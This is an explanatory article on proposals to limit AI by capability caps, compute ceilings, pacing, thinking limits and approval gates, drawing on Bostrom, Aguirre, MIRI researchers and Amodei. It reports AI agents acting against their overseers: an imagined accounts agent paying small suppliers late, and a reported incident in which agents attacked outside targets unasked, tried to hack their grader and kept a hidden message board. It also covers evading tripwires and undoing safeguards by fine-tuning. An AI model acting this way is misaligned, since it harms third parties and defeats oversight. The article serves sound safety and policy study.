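# Limiting AI by capping capability, slowing its thinking or requiring human approval: the proposals and the objections

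## What these limits are and why anyone proposes them

Capability control means limiting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do or is allowed to do. It differs from alignment, which means making a system aim at what its developers or users intend. The main proposals would cap how capable a system may become, slow the growth in capability from one system to the next, restrict how fast or how much a system thinks, or require it to get a person's approval before it acts.

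Suppose a company hands its accounts to an AI agent, which can use software tools to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent matches invoices against orders, pays suppliers from the company's bank account, chases customers who owe money and files the tax return. The finance director has told it to keep costs down.

A capability cap is a fixed limit on how capable an AI system may be. Under a cap, a company could only use agents below the limit. Such an agent might match invoices as well as any clerk but be no use for harder work, such as reorganising the company's subsidiaries to lower its tax bill. There is no single measure of general capability, so people who write caps usually choose a measurable proxy, such as the amount of computation used to build the system.

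Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. It would leave this year's agent unchanged but delay its replacement. The company might wait three years instead of one for an agent that can handle a merger, which would give its auditors and bank two more years to find out what the current agent gets wrong.

With a thinking limit, the company keeps the same agent but restricts how much or how fast it can think. The company might allow it a few seconds of computation for each invoice, or slow it to a pace a bookkeeper could follow, so that closing the month's books takes days instead of minutes. The agent would know as much tax law as before but would explore fewer ways of applying it.

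An approval gate is a point at which the system must stop until a person authorises the next action. Someone first has to decide which actions are consequential enough to need approval, such as any payment above $10,000 or the first payment to an unfamiliar bank account. Until it reaches a gate, the agent can be as capable and as fast as its developer can make it.

### How developers build and run these systems

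Such an agent is built around a model, a very large collection of numbers that determines how the system turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. Software gives the model examples or tasks, scores the results and adjusts the numbers slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce output. The developer pays most of the cost of training before the first customer arrives, while inference costs money every time the model runs.

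Engineers count computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s, operations per second, measures speed. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, performs 10^22 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips perform 10^26 FLOP in the same time. If they spend that time producing a model, the model's training compute is 10^26 FLOP. A cap on FLOP limits the total computation, but a developer under a cap on FLOP/s could still reach any total by running the chips for longer.

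A developer makes an agent by wrapping a model in software that passes its output to a tool, such as a bank's payment system, and feeds the result back to the model as its next input. A month of bookkeeping takes thousands of turns of this loop, and an operator can set a thinking limit or require human approval at any turn.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Chalmers's *The Singularity* traces the argument to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Pacing proposals try to slow this process. A research compute cap would limit the share of its computing power a developer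 could use to build better models, and a waiting period would bar a new model from working on its successors for a set time.

### The worry behind the limits

A system with the wrong aims does more harm the more capable it is, the faster it works and the freer it is to act. For example, an accounts agent might be told to keep costs down, but not who may lose out as a result. A weak agent would do this clumsily, and somebody would complain. A more capable one might work out that small suppliers rarely sue, and start paying them late. If it is also fast, it can do this across a thousand accounts before anyone reads the monthly report, and if it can use the bank account freely, it needs no one's approval.

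Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, treat this as a problem of requirements, the statements engineers use to specify what a system must do. They compare it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold but did not state the wish precisely enough. They doubt that anyone can specify requirements perfectly, and they add that even a perfect specification would not help with a malevolent system, which could ignore it.

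In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the difficulty as what economists call a principal-agent problem. One party acts for another, but has its own interests and knows things the other does not. A summary of Bostrom's chapter by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) gives the example of a buyer who hires someone to view houses. The buyer cannot tell how many houses that person really looked at, and the person mostly wants the fee. Bostrom found two such problems in AI development. The first is common: sponsors have to get the engineers they pay to serve the sponsors' interests. The second, which he called the control problem, is that the engineers have to get the AI system to do the same.

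Employers already use a mild form of these limits on people. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that society relies heavily on controlling the options and incentives of people whose objectives don't fully match those of others. He imagines an employee, Bob, who wants money for himself. His employer pays him for his work and keeps him away from the company bank account, and the law makes theft unattractive even if he could manage it. These controls don't require Bob to have good aims, but they do depend on how able he is, since his incentives might change if he became better at avoiding detection. Carlsmith concludes that the security, monitoring and enforcement around an AI system would have to grow with its capabilities.

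Nobody yet has a reliable way to verify the aims of an AI model, whereas an employer can at least form a view of a job candidate from references and long experience of other people. The numbers that make up a model don't include a readable list of its goals, and a model that behaves well during a test may have aims that would lead it to behave differently afterwards. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, records his view that developers cannot rely on watching how a system behaves.

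Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, prove that no general procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. Take any program, and write a second one that runs the first and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when the first one finishes. A perfect harm-checker could therefore tell whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. The theorem matters less in practice than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns a checker that must be right about all possible programs, while a developer needs to know about one. Engineers do verify restricted kinds of program, including some that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would fall outside any class restricted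 enough for those methods. A simpler obstacle with present models is that no one can determine their aims by inspecting their numerical parameters.

### Bostrom's two families of methods

Bostrom divided solutions to the control problem into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control prevents bad outcomes by limiting what the system can do. Motivation selection shapes what the system tries to do, and includes most of what researchers now call alignment. Developers could write goals or rules directly into the system, or give it a procedure for working out which values to follow. They could also start with a mind whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent, or give the system motives of deliberately limited scope, which Bostrom called domesticity. According to the IEET's summary, he held that either kind of method had to be in place before a system became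 superintelligent, because afterwards it might have a decisive advantage over the people trying to restrain it.

He listed four kinds of capability control, and Kaindl and Ferdigg reproduce his definitions, which come to this:

- Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world only through a restricted channel that people have approved in advance.
- Incentive methods place the system in surroundings where cooperation serves its own aims.
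- Stunting limits the system's cognitive abilities, or its power to affect its own key internal processes.
- Tripwires are diagnostic tests, possibly without the system's knowledge, joined to a mechanism that shuts it down if they detect dangerous activity.

Capability caps and thinking limits come from an older idea called stunting, which means deliberately limiting an AI's abilities. The IEET's examples of stunting include a smaller memory and slow hardware, which limits how fast an AI can think. Bostrom doubted that anyone could find the right amount of stunting. He was writing about one machine inside one project, whereas a legal cap would bind every developer in a country.

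Approval gates come from boxing, which means restricting an AI system's contact with the outside world. In the most extreme version the IEET describes, the system can only receive typed questions and answer yes or no, and human gatekeepers stand between it and everything else. The accounts agent is much less restricted. It can use many channels unattended and needs a person's approval for only a few.

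Pacing derives mostly from tripwires. Bostrom distinguished tripwires for behaviour (an attempt to get out of the box), for content (a suspicious change in the system's internal processing) and for ability. With an ability tripwire, developers test the system regularly and shut it down if it gains a new skill, comes close to some threshold or improves too quickly. Pacing also responds to rapid improvement, but by slowing the work instead of ending it. *Superintelligence 13* likens capability control as a whole to slowing down AI research, in that it is useful in the short term while people look for better solutions but is not a solution in itself. The same notes add that this view may be too pessimistic, since a system under control might help bring about a more stable situation.

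None of the four limits really derives from incentive methods. Bostrom's most detailed version used cryptographic reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that the system values above everything else. The first token would deliver 99% of all the satisfaction the system could ever get, and the second 99% of what remained. After two tokens the system would have 99.99% and almost nothing left to gain from a long-range plot. If betraying its operators carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating carried less than 1%, the system would do best to cooperate. The scheme changes only the system's choices, not its abilities, and according to the IEET's summary it seems to overlap with motivation selection.

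### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom defines superintelligence as a system smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and he described three forms of it. *Superintelligence 5* covers the first two. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems that divide into parts. In *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo summarise the book's third form, a quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

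In the accounts office, speed would mean closing a year's books over lunch, to the standard of a good accountant. A collective would be ten thousand copies of the agent, each assigned to one supplier and sharing what it finds with the others. Quality is harder to picture, but it might mean arranging the company's affairs in a way that no human accountant would have thought of or could easily follow afterwards.

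A limit on an AI's quality, speed or number of copies can leave the others unrestrained. A ceiling on training compute mainly limits quality, meaning how capable a single model can become, and does little to stop a company from running ten thousand copies of a permitted model. A cap on operations per second limits speed. A rule meant to restrain a large group of copies would have to limit their number or the total computation used for inference. An approval gate restricts what an AI may do without human approval, such as spending money from a bank account, but doesn't limit any of the three.

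### Who enforces the limit

Each limit also needs something to enforce it, either outside the model, such as law, hardware or permissions, or within it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorisations. A company can shrink that set by giving its accounts agent only the permissions its task needs, by having one party prepare a payment and another release it, or by requiring a hardware device for authorisation. The set grows if the agent obtains permissions that nobody meant it to have.

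A self-enforced limit is the model's own disposition to hold back, which comes from its training or its instructions. For example, the company can tell the agent to ask before it pays anyone more than $10,000, but if the agent pays without asking, the bank will still send the money. In Bostrom's scheme, such a limit is closer to domesticity than to boxing, so it counts as motivation selection even though its purpose is to restrict what the system does. It relies on the same aims that nobody can yet verify.

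Most of the limits can be enforced either from outside the agent or by the agent itself. An operator can cut off the agent's computation after a fixed amount, or instruct it to think briefly. A law can forbid a developer to use a new model for research during a waiting period, or the developer can train the model to decline such work. A ceiling on training compute can only be enforced from outside, because it binds the developer before the model exists. Some arrangements mix the two. If a bank holds every payment above $10,000 for a signature, the limit is external. If the agent sends the finance director only the payments it judges consequential, a human still approves those payments, but the agent decides which ones need approval.

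## The case for a ceiling on capability

No one can yet verify what an AI model aims at, and no one has shown how to make a system safe if it is much smarter than people. Supporters of a ceiling argue that until someone does, a developer who builds such a system is relying on luck. They say the safe course is not to build it, because people might not get a second chance if it went wrong. A ceiling below the dangerous level would protect people whether the system's aims turned out good or bad, so a government could impose one before anybody solves alignment. It would delay some benefits of stronger AI.

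Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues believe that developers are not on course to solve alignment in time, but they argue that even a 10% risk would justify a halt. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

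Anthony Aguirre is a physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that even if alignment succeeded, superhuman AI would concentrate power in a few companies, and a state might go to war to stop a rival from getting it first. He also doubts that people could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

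Scher and colleagues reject the alternative of building each stronger system, testing it and shelving the dangerous ones. They argue that no one can reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities. They also argue that the problem gets harder once a dangerous model exists, because governments then need to watch the computers that could run a copy as well as the places with enough chips to train one. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent a fortune on a system will be under great pressure to use it, and that others will be tempted to leak or steal it. On this view the ceiling has to apply before training starts, which is a problem for any rule based on what the finished model can do.

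### The Statement on Superintelligence and the bills that followed

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first signatories, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former White House adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By June 2026 the Statement had 134,015 signatures. It has no legal force and sets no capability threshold.

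Legislators in Britain and the United States proposed laws to ban superintelligence in September 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, which was drafted by ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such private members' bills rarely become law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had written rules. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass Congress, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). World leaders at the United Nations also called that month for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre's *Statement*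 (2026) welcomed the calls but said that the situation needed practical solutions.

Both bills define the systems they would ban by capability. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Del Schlangen objected in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The first half of the definition is open to that objection and too indefinite for a workable ceiling, because a court would have to decide how many domains make a broad range and which humans set the standard. Aguirre raises much the same difficulty about the phrase "human-level AI".

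### Holding a machine to human limits

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed a safety limit on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle roughly the range of tasks that people can. They wanted to build one no more capable than an average person. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its designers have deliberately limited it to match a human's ability. Designers had already done this for other reasons. Chatbot programmers added typing errors so that their programs would pass for people, and game developers made computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot.

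They first considered a limit on storage. The brain has about 5 × 10^14 synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, and at one bit each it could hold at most about 10^15 bits. They thought this limit far too generous for a machine, which might store information more compactly, and used Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that 10^7 bits would be enough to pass for human in conversation. They considered more than 10 Gb unsafe because the machine could then keep a copy of Wikipedia permanently available. Its working memory would hold two or three pointers to stored items, compared with about seven for people.

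A limit on speed was harder to set. An upper estimate for the brain is 10^17 operations per second, but a machine held to that figure might still outthink people, because evolution may not have made the brain's methods efficient. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore also proposed built-in delays, such as 100 milliseconds to take in a complex image and a decision time that increases with the complexity of the choice. The machine would also have to be unable to rewrite its own code or buy computing power online, or the hardware limits would have little effect.

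The proposal also lists human biases to build into the machine. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long a project will take, was meant to stop the machine from successfully planning a takeover. Functional fixedness would keep it using objects only in the ways people normally do, so that it would not hack anything. The spotlight effect would make it overestimate how many people were watching, so it would behave the same under light supervision as under heavy. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warned that some of these biases could also make the machine act irrationally. People who underestimate the difficulty of a plan, for example, often go ahead with it. Other biases on the list help only if the machine's aims are already good, so here the proposal still depends on alignment. Conservatism, for instance, would make the machine keep its original values, whether or not they were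 good.

Its storage limit would also exclude language models that are small by current standards. One made of 6.9 billion numbers takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which is over the limit whether "Gb" means gigabits or gigabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy conceded that a machine this constrained might not achieve general intelligence, and that nobody could extend their design into a safe superintelligence. Later proposals applied hardware limits to data centres instead of individual machines.

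### Ceilings on computation

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes a hard legal limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output of an AI model. When he published this figure in March 2025, it was larger than the training compute of any existing model, and he meant regulators to adjust it as they learned more. Developers would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP to a regulator, at first in good-faith quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output. A second limit would restrict how fast a model runs.

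Aguirre chose computation because governments can control it. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders in seconds, whereas chips are physical objects and a leading model needs thousands of them. He compares large amounts of computation to enriched uranium, which is also scarce, expensive and very hard to produce. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch AI chips. Another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, and a few firms, including Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. Those few companies could help a government check compliance. Computation is also easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much a training run will use before it begins.

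A regulator ultimately wants to limit danger. Aguirre describes computation as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, but both proxies are imprecise. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ widely in ability if one developer has better data or methods, and since methods keep improving, a fixed ceiling admits stronger models over time. And a small model trained only on virology could be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertising copy. Aguirre treats his ceiling as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He accepts that it probably would not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless regulators set it quite low.

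Scher and colleagues propose a much lower ceiling. Under their agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's figure. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Some models already in use took more computation to train than the ban would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale.

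| Computation | What happens there | Proposal | Time to reach it with 10,000 chips at 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring begin | Scher and colleagues | 17 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Scher and colleagues | 28 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | Reporting begins | Keep the Future Human | 12 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Keep the Future Human | 3 years |

Advocates of a ceiling disagree by a factor of a thousand about where to set it, which reflects how little anyone knows about where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They would rather err on the low side, because a ceiling set too high could be fatal. They also expect better methods to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect.

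To stop anyone from training a large model in secret, the agreement would forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s each, they would take about two years at full speed to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about a week to pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22. The chip rule would therefore be much better at preventing secret violations of the ban than of the monitoring requirement.

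The agreement would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. The restrictions would cover work that leads towards superintelligence or would defeat the agreement's verification methods, but not narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

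This ceiling could stay in place for decades. The conditions for lifting it might include years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Some AI companies hope to solve alignment sooner by having AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and that building more capable ones adds to the risk the research is meant to remove. They acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist today and suggest building up to the agreement in stages.

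### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Many AI systems could do serious harm without reaching Aguirre's computation limit. For these he proposes rules that depend on the kind of system as well as its size. He argues that the most acute danger comes from combining autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). People are so effective because they have all three, and a machine that matched the most capable humans in all three could replace people wholesale.

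People keep some control over a system if it lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own and may drive better than its owner, but it cannot run a company. A brilliant general system that only answers questions leaves people to decide whether to act on the answers. A personal assistant with wide duties and modest abilities can cause problems, but its owner can probably fix them.

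Aguirre would write this distinction into liability law. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if nobody proved them at fault. Every company responsible for the product would be jointly liable, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Systems that lack one of the properties, or whose makers can guarantee that one is manageable, would stay under ordinary fault-based rules. For example, an accounts agent is autonomous and fairly general. Its maker could avoid the harshest liability by keeping it weak, confining it to bookkeeping, or having it propose payments that a person then sends. Aguirre hopes that companies would respond by building what he calls Tool AI, which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three properties.

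The argument is strongest when the risk is that a system will escape human control. It is weaker on misuse, because a malicious person can supply whatever the system lacks. Aguirre himself would put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it were narrow and passive. Autonomy is also easy to restore, since anyone with access to a passive model can turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools. For widely available models, Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any guardrail they can.

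### Removing particular abilities

The virology case points to a narrower kind of ceiling, in which a developer builds a strong general model but ensures it lacks certain abilities. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat this as a separate goal from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since a response that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational ones. A capability limit would not depend on context. Under their scheme, nothing would justify detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal, so no phrasing of the request should produce them. They answer the objection that a fully aligned model would need no such limit by arguing that there should be a hard backstop for when alignment fails.

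Developers can impose these limits on the training data, on the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or on the system around the finished model. Checks in the surrounding system, such as software that blocks a request or withholds access to a bank account, can give firm guarantees in some cases. But if a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the checks. Siddiqui and colleagues describe evidence that adjusting the weights after training often suppresses an ability instead of removing it, so further training can bring it back. Filtering the training data avoids this problem, at least in principle, because the model never learns the excluded material.

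*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The team trained one model on all the text. For the others, it first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. Software searched each document for suspicious terms, such as "pathogen". If it found at least two, it either discarded the document or passed it to a second program that judged the content, depending on the version of the filter. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training, and the two-step version used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

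The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them, or training the finished models a little further on chosen text. Fine-tuning could undo earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool, and no defence the team tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The team measured dangerous knowledge with harmless, public multiple-choice questions. It trained its models only far enough to answer about half of them correctly, where guessing would get a quarter, so the experiment shows that filtering can keep out fairly modest knowledge.

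In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering a subject out of the training data became more effective as models grew, whether they removed individual tokens or whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and tested models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about a 30th. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost little elsewhere, apart from a slight drop in biology. Leading models have far more than 1.8 billion weights, so the trend would have to continue a long way to apply to them.

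Filtering can also be combined with other methods. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and periodically adjusted the model during training to make it worse at predicting such text. An attacker trying to restore the lost performance of a model with a billion weights then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and ESM3-open, whose training data leaves out a large set of viral proteins. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on the missing genomes can still improve some of its dual-use abilities, those useful for both legitimate research and weapons.

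Siddiqui and colleagues recognise that vaccine developers need much of the same virology as a weapon maker, and that a model might reconstruct the removed knowledge from harmless facts. They argue that even imperfect removal is worthwhile, because most attackers have limited resources and making an attack harder will stop many of them. That is a good reason to filter out knowledge of pathogens, which is largely contained in identifiable documents. Filtering helps much less with the fear of losing control of a system, because that fear concerns general abilities such as planning and deception, which a model can learn from novels and business reports as easily as from anything a filter would flag.

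## The case for slowing the growth of capability

A cap on capability has to specify how much is too much, and no one knows. Advocates of pacing would instead limit how fast capability grows. They argue that much safety work takes time, however many people work on it. Researchers need months with a new model to find out how it misbehaves, engineers need time to secure the data centres that hold it, and legislatures are slower than either. AI systems have also begun to do the research that produces better AI systems. If that makes capability grow faster and faster, safety work will fall further behind unless somebody slows the growth.

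AI may speed up safety research too, but the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, doubts that this will be enough. Lifland (2026) writes in the group's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that even with such help, nobody is within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence.

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says safe development depends on progress in safety methods, the ability to judge risk, and the ability to hold capability back when safety requires it. On this account, restraint matters most while the methods and the judgement are poor. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes pacing as choosing how fast to go, speeding up when security is good and slowing down when institutions can't keep up. He also complains that no one knows what "pacing"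 means in practice.

### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer did so.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense because there was little use for the extra time. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for the lead. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers could have learned little from them about how a dangerous system might go wrong. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

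*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing too early freezes development when safety work achieves little, and also keeps people from learning at what point development becomes dangerous. It recommends caps that rise over time, at a rate regulators can adjust.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind by September 2026. He writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He had already said in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies.

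The other development was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other outside targets without being asked to. They also tried to hack the system grading them. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models had shared what amounted to a message board for months of training, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the attack. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that more capable agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That forecast is speculative, but the incident is good evidence that a leading developer could lose track of what its agents were doing. Amodei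 says that similar, less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Many people in the industry had reached the same view before him. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

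Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, and Anthropic immediately committed to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, though antitrust law makes such an agreement difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to negotiate an agreement with authoritarian ones. The usual objection is that China would catch up. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China.

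### Capping the computing power for research

An AI developer uses some of its chips to answer customers' questions and screen those questions for misuse. It uses others to train new models, test ideas for training them better, and run the AI agents that help with the research. A research compute cap limits the share of computing that may go into making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of how a company might divide its computing before and after such a cap.

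| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To show that it was obeying the cap, the company would log every job on its chips, recording who started it, which data it used and how long it ran. It would convert different types of chip into a common unit, then sort the jobs by whether they contributed to capability. A project that improved both safety and capability would count as capability research, though Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary between the two kinds of research is hard to define precisely. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them against the logs. Dean and Larsen (2026), in the longer web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*,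 suggest a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as harmless. They think extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

In August the AI Futures Project had suggested a way to avoid most of the sorting. The government would set minimum shares of computing, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Developers would have to publish the code and results from their safety computing, with limited exceptions. A company that hid capability research in its safety share would therefore be paying for work its competitors could also use. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less useful.

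A cap on research computing slows progress as soon as it takes effect, because AI research depends on experiments and experiments need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses this dependence as a reason to doubt that AI could improve itself explosively through better software alone. Even AIs that could do research without rest might have to wait for hardware to test their ideas. Larsen and Dean prefer to cap research at 15% of a company's computing power. A company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would keep less than a quarter of its research computing. Research would slow to 23% of its former speed if speed were proportional to computing power, or to 48% if it were proportional to the square root of computing power.

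The cap's effect on speed would fade if the company kept buying chips. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, reports that computing power grows about 2.8-fold each year in the AI Futures Project's model. At that rate, the company's research computing would return to its old level after about 17 months. Without the cap, it would have grown just as fast from a higher starting point, so a fixed percentage cap works more like a single long delay than a lasting speed limit. Larsen and Dean's own rough estimate is similar. They think a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

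A lasting slowdown would need a limit on how fast computing power grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures progress by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length. The paper tests part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families and finds the predicted roughly linear relationship between the logarithms of training compute and task length.

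### Making new models wait

A waiting period limits which models can help with research. If a developer finishes a model on 1 March under a 90-day rule, it may test the model, sell it and use it for security immediately, but its researchers must use older models until 30 May. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, because the public would see what a model can do before it starts helping to build the next one.

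Waiting to use a new model slows research more when that model is much better at research than the current one. Three months with a slightly weaker model makes little difference while AI only helps people write code, but it slows everything down once AI does the research. Suppose the speed of research depends entirely on the model doing it, and new models double that speed every twelve months. A three-month wait would then make research about 16% slower. If the speed doubled every two months, research would be about 65% slower. The delays also compound, because slower research means that the next model arrives later, and its use is then delayed too.

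A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is improving itself quickly, which is the situation its advocates fear. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, since they should expect the rule to have little effect. A waiting period would also delay the point at which a model doing research became capable enough to sabotage that research or train its successor to share its aims.

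In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would prefer to use both, because the cap would slow progress immediately and the slowdown from the waiting period would grow over time.

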